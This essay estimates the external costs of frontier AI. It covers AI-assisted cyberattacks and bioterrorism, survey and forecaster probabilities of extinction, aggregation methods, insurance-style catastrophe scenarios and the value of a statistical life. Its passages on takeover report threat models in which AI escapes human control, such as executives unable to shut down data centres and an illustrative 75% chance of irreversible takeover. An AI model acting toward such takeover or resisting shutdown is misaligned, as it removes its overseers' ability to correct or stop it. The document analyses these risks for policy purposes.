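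Very unlikely disasters can explain much of that excess. The typical expert put the chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, even without better AI, at about one in a thousand. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. People find it hard to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but the difference can change the estimate by billions of dollars.

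The respondents' answers about proportions are more useful. Experts thought the capability would make a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage 3.5 times as likely, and superforecasters thought 3 times. From the same group's baseline probabilities, Halstead and Righetti calculated that the first major worm had an expected cost of about $2.4 billion a year according to experts and $1 billion according to superforecasters. Applying the multipliers to these baselines gives increases of about $6 billion and $2 billion a year, in line with the risk model. The respondents had read a draft of the report before answering, so the agreement is not fully independent.

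The cost of a release depends on how long the extra harm lasts. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and they can fix software before selling it, but fixes take time to reach users. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after a release, but find the later effect unclear. If so, a release causes a burst of harm rather than a steady yearly loss, and an annual figure could overstate the total. Giving defenders the model first should reduce this harm. Most respondents thought a four-month head start would lower the risk, as would keeping the model behind safeguards, but they disagreed widely about how much.

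When the survey closed in January 2026, before Mythos, the typical expert expected AI to reach this capability in the early 2030s. Yet Mythos produced working exploits 181 times for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would qualify if someone released it with open weights and no safeguards.

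Blackouts look less sensitive to AI. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a $100 billion loss would require cutting off about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The number of people affected does not determine the cost, though. Insurance Journal describes a scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million people lose power at a cost of $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

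Lack of one difficult skill keeps most attackers from using worms, and an AI model could supply that skill. Van der Merwe found no single obstacle like this to attacking the grid, where an attacker would need to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. An AI model that let unskilled people do that would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere. The most capable governments may already be able to do it, but they have reason to fear retaliation. A release would have to raise the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout by a full percentage point to add even $1 billion a year to the expected loss. GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage easier to carry out and a more useful warning level for developers.

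### Biological attacks

Harm from biological misuse is first measured in deaths. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sets out a way to estimate expected deaths from a test result for one narrow danger, that of an individual or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti starts with the number of people at three levels of scientific training, then estimates what share of each group could make a virus, what share would get past other obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. The values come from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

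Suppose a controlled trial found that the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza rose by 10 percentage points with help from an AI model, and that experts judged the model's help with planning satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the estimates would change as follows, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
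| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, according to reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely than trained biologists to try. The reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, were commenting on Righetti's report, so their agreement adds limited support.

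Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, or roughly $8 million a death. As a price, this is probably too low even if every input is right, because the 14,000 is the median of the simulated results. An expected loss should use the mean, which gives rare, enormous results their full weight. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the means would be about 58,000 deaths a year with the AI help and 8,000 without it. The increase would be about 50,000 deaths a year, valued at more than $400 billion.

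One informal guess from online discussion is higher still, at about 100,000 expected deaths a year if developers released the weights of AI models that could significantly help amateurs, instead of keeping them behind good safeguards. At Righetti's rate, that would be over $800 billion a year, about six times the cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues calculate for downloadable weights. No published calculation supports the guess.

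A reply compared the guess with deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed on average about 0.029% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. At today's population, that would be about 2.4 million people a year. The guess amounts to an increase of about 4%, which is small next to natural disease. Whether this counts against the guess is unclear, and the person who made the comparison did not claim to know. The historical average comes almost entirely from natural outbreaks, so it does not help estimate how many people would attempt an attack or how many of them would succeed.

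Anterola and colleagues also applied their formula to biological attacks, but declined to give a figure. There is some record of each factor for cybercrime, so better data can correct a bad guess. But there have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can supply numbers, but there are too few past attacks to check them against.

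The available tests don't fill the gap. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so help with one stage may achieve little. Someone with an 80% chance at one stage and a 1% chance at another has a 0.8% chance of passing both, and perfect help with the first stage raises that only to 1%. AI models help most with information, while lack of materials and practical laboratory skill still stops most people. Trials that cover more of the process show smaller and less regular effects. In Anthropic's trials, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, but Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error. Anterola and colleagues add that the protection from practical barriers may not last, because biological design tools and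 laboratory automation are weakening them and because an attacker blocked on one route can sometimes take another.

These are good reasons to distrust any single figure for a particular AI model. Righetti's figures apply only if a model passes the hypothetical trial, and they would change if the real result were 2 percentage points instead of 10. But the biological term could be too large to leave out of a price. If each death is valued at about $8 million, even 1,000 extra expected deaths a year would cost $8 billion, close to the top of the range for worms.

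## Where the probabilities of catastrophe come from

Estimates of misuse can start from counts of attackers and past attacks. The outcomes people fear most, human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI, have never happened, so their probabilities come from asking people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists estimates of 0% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, roughly 10% to 25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about 50% from the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. Much of this spread is real disagreement, but some of it comes from people answering different questions.

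### What a probability has to specify

A probability can be used in a price only if it refers to a specific event, because the loss depends on the event. Extinction would kill everyone, while a loss of control might leave most people alive under rulers they cannot remove. Even "AI takeover" is vague. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project in mid-2026, points out that a takeover would probably happen in many steps. At an early step, a chief executive might no longer be able to switch off the company's own data centre. By a late step, more than a billion people might be dead. Multiplying the probability of the early step by the loss from the late one would overstate the expected cost.

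The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A 10% chance of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over a century and about 1% a year if spread over a decade.

The last requirement is an assumption about policy and the pace of development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. If the laboratory develops at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then builds the same models up to a year late, the probability falls to 8%, provided safety research is productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a set ceiling. The inputs are assumptions, but the results show how much the probability can change when only the plan changes. A forecaster who says "10%" has usually averaged over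 many such plans, including some in which governments intervene.

### Surveys and tournaments

The most quoted survey is by Grace and colleagues, who questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024. They asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, without setting a deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years. The two means are close, so either researchers expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the period.

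Although the median is low, *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. These answers are now three years old and predate most of the progress that has alarmed people in 2026.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. The organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The added word "unimpeded" and the gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but the organizers also point out that the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. At a summit of people working on AI safety, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

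Another approach is to ask people with a record of accurate predictions, since building AI systems does not make someone good at forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, an unsigned reference page, gives the superforecasters' probability of extinction from AI as 0.38% and describes the experts' as higher. The superforecasters' figure is about a thirteenth of the researchers' median, partly because the researchers' question also covered disempowerment.

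It is hard to know how much weight to give the superforecasters' record. They earned it on questions that resolved within months or a few years, where they could learn from their mistakes. Nobody can build a record on extinction or collect a reward for predicting it correctly. Growiec and Prettner mention this problem with Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% in February 2025, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. A user who cares about the site's scores should always predict survival, because the scores are worthless if humanity doesn't survive. That incentive pushes the figure down by an unknown amount.

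### Laboratory staff and the 75% figure

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of ">10% within the next decade". According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about later systems that might improve themselves.

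Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor reported. This figure and the 50% in Growiec and Prettner's list may refer to different events and periods, so the lower figure does not show that Hinton has become more optimistic. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, spoke of "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon but gave no number. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Christiano was describing a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months.

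Staff at AI companies have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a reason to take their concerns seriously. But colleagues see the same evidence and discuss it with each other, so ten worried employees of one laboratory provide much less evidence than ten independent estimates. This is a better reason for caution than the one given by critics quoted by Axios, who say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents. That motive does not easily explain a warning from someone who has just resigned.

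The AI Futures Project's 75% is much higher than Hubinger's figure and much more specific. It covers the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's example, this period lasts a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors limited the risk each company could take, the chance would fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

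The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example", as what hypothetical risk assessors might conclude, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making such systems safe. Gan then fitted a model to these numbers, so the 75% in that paper is the same illustrative figure and adds no evidence that it is correct.

| Who gave the figure | Event | Period | Policy and pace assumed | Probability |
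|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | None stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None stated | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None stated | About 8% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
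| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | 18 months between two milestones | Full speed | 75%, as an example |

Only the last row fills every column, and it is the only row that nobody put forward as a forecast. Its 75% is also conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the chance of a takeover by, say, 2030 is 75% multiplied by the chance that such a takeoff happens by then. Estimates of that second chance change quickly. In mid-2026, the team's median dates for fully automated coding ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November, new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research had led all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) to expect a later milestone, AI that can replace a company's human researchers, in 2027.

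### Combining the answers

Calculating a price requires a single probability, so someone has to combine the answers, and the choice of method can change the result several-fold. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. I chose these numbers so that their median (5%) and mean (about 16%) match those of the researchers' survey.

The median is the middle answer, and the arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, converted back into a probability. A probability *p* has odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so 60% becomes 1.5. The expected losses below again assume a catastrophe costing $1,000 trillion.

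| Method | Combined probability | Expected loss | If the lowest answer were 0.1% | If the highest answer were 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | $50 trillion | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16.2% | $162 trillion | 16.2% | 22.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | $26 trillion | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The usual argument for the arithmetic mean is that expected loss is proportional to probability. If each of the five people is equally likely to be right, the average of their answers is both the overall chance of catastrophe and the expected loss per dollar at stake. Using the median discards one person's view that catastrophe is more likely than not.

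The dispute is over whether the five are equally likely to be right. If they have all seen the same evidence and each has made a random error in judging it, the truth probably lies nearer the middle, and the person who said 60% may have made the largest error. That answer makes up 74% of the sum used to calculate the arithmetic mean. Taking the geometric mean of the odds limits its influence but gives very low answers a lot of influence. Raising the lowest answer from 0.01% to 0.1%, a difference few people can judge reliably, increases the result by more than half. An answer of zero would make the combined probability zero, whatever the other four people said.

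The arithmetic mean is the better default for an expected cost, because the other methods can give almost no weight to a well-founded warning from a minority. But its reliability depends on whose estimates are included. Adding a few members of the Harvard audience to the five would raise the mean a lot without adding any evidence about AI.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that the spread of possible risks matters at least as much as the central estimate. In most models of AI catastrophe, several steps must all happen. If we are unsure how likely each step is, multiplying the probabilities gives many possible worlds in which the risk is very low and a few in which it is high. Bates takes the optimistic view that we probably live in a low-risk world, but acknowledges that a pessimist could stress how bad the others are. An expected cost must still include those high-risk worlds. The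 spread also makes research more valuable, because evidence about which kind of world we live in could justify a much higher or lower price.

### Catastrophes nobody has thought of

A survey answer combines every route to disaster into one number, including routes the respondent has never considered. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that the inability to list these routes is the central problem in estimating AI risk. When a new drug might damage the liver, regulators already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts can't estimate the probability of many possible harms because nobody has described them. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

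Carpenter and colleagues propose to work through the unknown events by writing them down, one at a time:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what, where and when.
2. Insurance underwriters, the people who price risks for a living, estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
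4. The agency adds the estimates together into a running total of expected loss.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory, and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system closes.

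A scenario's contribution to the expected annual loss is its annual frequency multiplied by its average loss. If underwriters expected an attack once in 200 years at a cost of $100 billion, it would add $500 million a year. An analyst who wrote no scenarios but had a one-in-five chance of thinking of this one would count $100 million of that on average and miss $400 million. Carpenter and colleagues derive the general version of this result. It gives the analyst's error relative to the underwriters' estimates, which could also be wrong.

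The obvious objection is that losses estimated from invented scenarios are themselves invented. Carpenter and colleagues concede that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". In their mathematics, they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so the errors make the total less certain but don't push it up or down. If underwriters consistently overrate vivid scenarios, or dismiss anything without precedent, the total will be biased, and writing more scenarios won't correct it.

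The proposed safeguard is to separate the people who write catastrophe scenarios from the underwriters who estimate how often they would occur. An underwriter with no stake in a scenario is free to give it a frequency close to zero. This should reduce exaggeration if underwriters become more sceptical as scenarios become more extreme, but that is an assumption of the model that nobody has tested on AI. Separation does less to prevent underestimation when everyone in the insurance business overlooks the same risk.

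Detailed scenarios also make it harder to assign probabilities. One US government scenario has a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. This detail makes the loss easier to calculate, but the chance of exactly that event is almost zero. A frequency makes sense only for a wider class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American city centres. Analysts have to decide where each class ends, and if two classes overlap, the total counts some disasters twice.

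### Copying the terrorism-insurance exercise

The Atlanta scenario comes from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the United States set up after the attacks of September 2001. Once a year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI.

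In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and an assumption about how soon the cloud service recovers. They estimate their losses and how much of them the government would pay, given that it covers most losses above a threshold. All but the smallest insurers in this market have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. The whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

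This is a working institution, and it would be cheap to copy. But the exercise mainly estimates losses, not the chance that the attack happens. Copied unchanged, it would improve the loss term in a price for AI but not the probability term. A version for AI would need to estimate the probability too, as *Dark Speculation* proposes. Insurers would also count mainly what their policies cover, such as damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers, and an event that killed everyone would produce no claims.

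Carpenter and colleagues expect critics to say that AI catastrophes could be global and trigger one another, unlike a bomb in one city. They answer that an engineered disease or a large cyberattack would do kinds of damage that insurers already have to estimate, whether or not AI was involved. They also note that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001 but now has a thriving insurance market. That market is weaker evidence than it looks because the government carries much of the extreme risk, so insurers can stay in business without having correctly estimated the chance of a huge attack.

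Records of real events would provide a check on estimates for hypothetical ones. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack the data on frequency and severity that they need to set prices. Underwriters could estimate the yearly number and cost of modest incidents, then compare their estimates with the database a few years later. Accurate estimates would make their judgement of larger disasters somewhat more credible, though accuracy about ordinary fraud is only weak evidence of accuracy about extinction.

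### Why this year's models cannot carry the whole probability

Even if everyone agreed on a 10% chance of catastrophe over the next ten years, it would be wrong to multiply 10% by the loss and charge the result to the models on sale today. Most of that risk may come from future models and from decisions about them that nobody has made yet. This is why Hubinger can consistently put the risk above 10% for the decade but low for existing models. Charging the full 10% to each year's models would also count the same risk ten times.

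Dividing the probability by ten is not much better, because the danger probably rises as models become more capable. The calculation is easier with hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not occurred yet, because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added across years. A 10% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, which the table spreads over the decade in two ways. The doubling is an illustrative assumption.

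| | Hazard the same every year | Hazard doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the first year | 1.05% | 0.01% |
| Probability in the tenth year, if none has occurred before | 1.05% | 5.1% |
| Expected loss in the first year, if a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion | $10.5 trillion | $103 billion |

Both columns give 10% over the decade, but the first-year loss differs by a factor of about 100.

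The same applies to the 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. All of that hazard arises after AI has fully automated coding, so the figure excludes models from before that point. Even within the 18 months, Gan models the hazard as rising steeply. Without protection from safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times a ceiling of close to 1% a month.

An early model may still account for part of the later risk if it helps its developer build a dangerous successor sooner. Estimating that share requires knowing how much one more model changes the path of development, and no survey of total risk has included that question.

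## Putting a value on the lives of people alive today

The loss from a catastrophe would consist mostly of deaths, so estimating AI's external cost requires a money value for a life. Governments already use one, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), when they decide how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. The VSL is what people pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk.

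### How wages reveal a VSL

Suppose two jobs are alike except that the more dangerous one kills one extra worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Workers who take it accept $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million. Among 10,000 such workers, the extra pay totals $10 million a year and the extra risk kills one worker on average, but none of them has agreed to certain death for that sum.

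Purchases give the same kind of evidence. If drivers will pay up to $500 for a device that cuts their chance of dying by one in 20,000, their VSL is also $10 million.

The theory behind this fits on one slide by Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (Lashkari, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*). Let π be the risk of death, *w* the worker's pay and *u*(*w*) the satisfaction the worker gets from it. The worker is equally content with any combination of risk and pay that keeps (1 − π) × *u*(*w*) constant. When π is small, the extra pay needed per unit of extra risk is

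VSL = *u*(*w*) ÷ *u*′(*w*)

where *u*′(*w*) is the satisfaction from one more dollar. Richer people have more to lose by dying and get less from another dollar, so they have a higher VSL.

In real labour markets, dangerous jobs are often dirty or exhausting too, which raises their pay and inflates the estimate. The people who take these jobs may mind danger less than most, which lowers the estimate. Workers may also misjudge the risk.

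The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in 2026, gives a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025. The department still uses the method from its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which gave $9.1 million for 2012. Rising prices and real incomes account for the whole increase. Many economists use a round $10 million.

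Other parts of the US government have become less willing to use a VSL. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, though its administrator said it would still consider lives saved (ABC News 2026). In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) object that EPA still publishes costs to industry, even though these are also uncertain, and discusses that uncertainty in only six lines of its analysis. Two years earlier, EPA had estimated that a stricter limit on particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and yield up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, or about $10 million per death prevented.

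### Jones's safety budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to human extinction. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. Jones claims only that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of that size, not that 4% was the right amount.

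In the model, a typical person consumes part of a fixed income and spends the rest, *x*, on making AI safer. There is a single risk of extinction, δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Surviving is worth *V*, marked down by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. The person should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar is worth the same either way:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

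The left side is the satisfaction from consuming one more dollar when consumption is *c*. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this into a product of three factors:

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of life**

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety. For a rough answer, Jones picks a low value for each factor:

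- Effectiveness is 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level.
- The extinction risk is 1% over the next two decades.
- The value of life is 180, because $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023.

The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety. In the January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but changed this to "could be optimal" in the March version. The weaker wording is sensible because only the 180 is based on measurements. The 1% is a round number lower than most experts' estimates, and the 0.01 is a guess.

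The full model gives a much larger budget. Jones assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

The budget depends on the starting risk. The table's rows for 0.38% and 5% come from solving Jones's equation again with two survey estimates of total risk, assuming all of that risk falls within the next ten years.

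| Extinction risk without safety spending | Best budget, share of GDP per year | Source of the risk figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | Jones's example of a very low risk |
| 0.38% | 5.3% | Tournament superforecasters |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | Jones, roughly the Covid-19 level |
| 1% | 15.8% | Jones's baseline |
| 2% | 23.2% | Jones's upper value |
| 5% | 33% | Median AI researcher in 2023 |

The budget grows more slowly than the risk because each dollar given up reduces well-being more than the last, and because the cheapest safety gains come first. Jones probably overstates the first effect. He assumes that extra dollars lose their value at a rate well above the range that Lashkari draws from research on how VSL varies with income. With a rate from that range, the baseline budget would be 18% to 20%.

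Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate test: multiply the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by what people would pay to remove all the removable risk (60% of a year's GDP). If the result is below 1, the best budget is zero. With the baseline values shown, the result is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if people could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, it would be 0.6.

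Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Jones chose these ranges rather than estimating them, so the 33.1% is not the probability that safety spending is a waste. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

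These results all exclude future generations, whose value Jones sets at zero in the baseline. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue, without appealing to the distant future, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Why a safety budget is not an external cost

Jones's budget is the amount worth spending to reduce a risk, while a marginal external cost is the harm from increasing it. The two can move in opposite directions. If no safety measure worked, the best safety budget would be zero, and so would a tax based on it, even though training one more dangerous model would still put everyone's life at risk.

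The same equation can still provide part of the external cost. Lashkari rewrites it as 1 ÷ VSL = −δ′(*x*). At a VSL of $10 million, people should keep spending until one more dollar per person lowers the risk by one in 10 million. By the same valuation, a developer that raises the risk by one in 10 million does each person a dollar's worth of harm. For the lives at stake, then,

**marginal external cost = added probability of extinction × the sum of everyone's VSL**

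The sum should leave out people who are party to the transaction, but they are too few to affect a worldwide total.

Jones's model has no variable for the number of models trained or the compute used, so it can't show how much one more model or unit of compute adds to the risk. Lashkari also questions whether safety spending and AI development are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development.

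The model also has no externality, because the person who pays for safety is the person whose life is at risk. Jones discusses AI companies only at the end, noting the "huge externalities" of their actions and suggesting a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. A full estimate of the external cost would also subtract benefits to outsiders, which Jones considers in a separate paper on how much extinction risk faster growth could justify.

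### One extra chance in a million

Suppose, for illustration, that one more model raises the probability of human extinction by one in a million. The cost depends heavily on whose lives are counted and the value placed on each. Among 340 million Americans, the expected number of deaths is 340, which at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million comes to $3.4 billion. Among 8.2 billion people worldwide, the expected number is 8,200, and the cost at the same VSL is $82 billion.

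Between these two figures are estimates that adjust VSL for income. The usual formula is

VSL in a country = US VSL × (income per person there ÷ US income per person)^ε

where ε, the income elasticity, is roughly the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Lashkari cites estimates of about 0.5 to 1. With an elasticity of 1, someone with a tenth of the average American's income has a VSL of $1 million. With 0.5, it is $3.2 million. In a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that European GDP per person and European VSL estimates are both about half the American level, which fits an elasticity near 1.

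At an elasticity of exactly 1, the worldwide total is the American total multiplied by the ratio of the world economy to the American one. GovAI used a ratio of 3.8 for cybercrime, which gives $13 billion here. The table's figure for an elasticity of 0.5 is calculated as if everyone outside the United States earned the average for the rest of the world, about $11,000 a year. This overstates the result somewhat, because incomes there vary so much.

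| Lives counted | Cost with a US VSL of $10 million | With $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Americans only | $3.4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Everyone, elasticity of 1 | $13 billion | $18 billion |
| Everyone, elasticity of 0.5 | $31 billion | $44 billion |
| Everyone, at the US VSL | $82 billion | $116 billion |

These figures are for immediate deaths. If the catastrophe is ten years away, a typical 40-year-old would by then have 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones values that person's life at $7.5 million and then discounts it at about 1% a year. The same steps would lower the $82 billion to about $56 billion.

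### Should a life count for less in a poorer country?

The American-only figure assigns no value to the lives of the 96% of people who live outside the United States. A national government might use this figure, just as EPA has counted only domestic climate damage, but it leaves out most of the external cost.

The case for adjusting the VSL by income is strongest when the people at risk also pay for the protection. With a lower VSL, a poor country would not have to spend $10 million to prevent each road death when its people would rather keep that money for food, schools and clinics.

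This argument is much weaker for an external cost. An AI developer in California would be imposing a risk on villagers in Malawi, not selling them safety. Their low incomes limit what they could pay to stop it, but their deaths would be no less of a loss to them. Pricing lives by income would also make it cheaper to create a danger that mainly threatened poor countries. Because extinction would kill everyone, adjusting for income would change only the total cost.

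Some economists offset the lower VSLs that an income adjustment gives poorer people by putting more weight on each dollar a poor person loses. If a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, this weighting exactly cancels an income adjustment with an elasticity of 1. Everyone then has a VSL of $10 million, where each dollar is worth what it is worth to an average American, and the total returns to $82 billion.

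Another option is to value every life at the world average, which is about $1.6 million at an elasticity of 1 and gives a total of $13 billion. This also treats people equally, so equal treatment alone does not require the US figure. But the US figure seems the better choice when an American company creates the risk, because it holds the company to the standard American regulators apply to risks at home, where they use the same VSL for rich and poor.

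### What happens when everyone is at risk

Multiplying $10 million by 8.2 billion people gives $82,000 trillion, or about 700 years of world output. With an elasticity of 1, the loss is still nearly $13,000 trillion, or about 110 years of output. The world's wealth is worth only a few years of output, so humanity could not pay either sum, and neither can be what it would pay to avoid certain extinction.

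The price people put on tiny risks of death can't be scaled up to value certain death. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $10 million to be killed, and most people could not raise $10 million to save themselves. Wealth limits what people can pay to avoid death, but not the compensation they would demand to accept it, which may be infinite when death is certain. That compensation is arguably the better measure of harm imposed on people who never agreed to it, so the world's wealth does not limit the size of the loss.

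Jones's full solution gives a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP. Simple multiplication, which treats each dollar of income given up as equally painful, gives 40%. Jones says this shortcut is not valid for amounts this large.

*Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that a society should not necessarily prevent every disaster that looks worth preventing on its own. Suppose people would give up 60% of their income to prevent a pandemic and 60% to prevent a nuclear war, and preventing each would cost 50%. Preventing either one makes sense alone, but paying for both would leave nothing to live on. Paying for the first makes it more painful to pay for the second, so analysts have to consider large projects together. In later work, which Jones cites, Martin and Pindyck used the VSL to include deaths as well as lost consumption.

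This problem largely doesn't apply to a marginal external cost. An extra one-in-a-million chance of death costs each American $10, or about 0.02% of a year's consumption. That risk is a hundredth of the one in the two-jobs example, so using the VSL doesn't require extrapolating to larger risks. The $82,000 trillion is only an intermediate step in the calculation, which doesn't assume that humanity would pay it.

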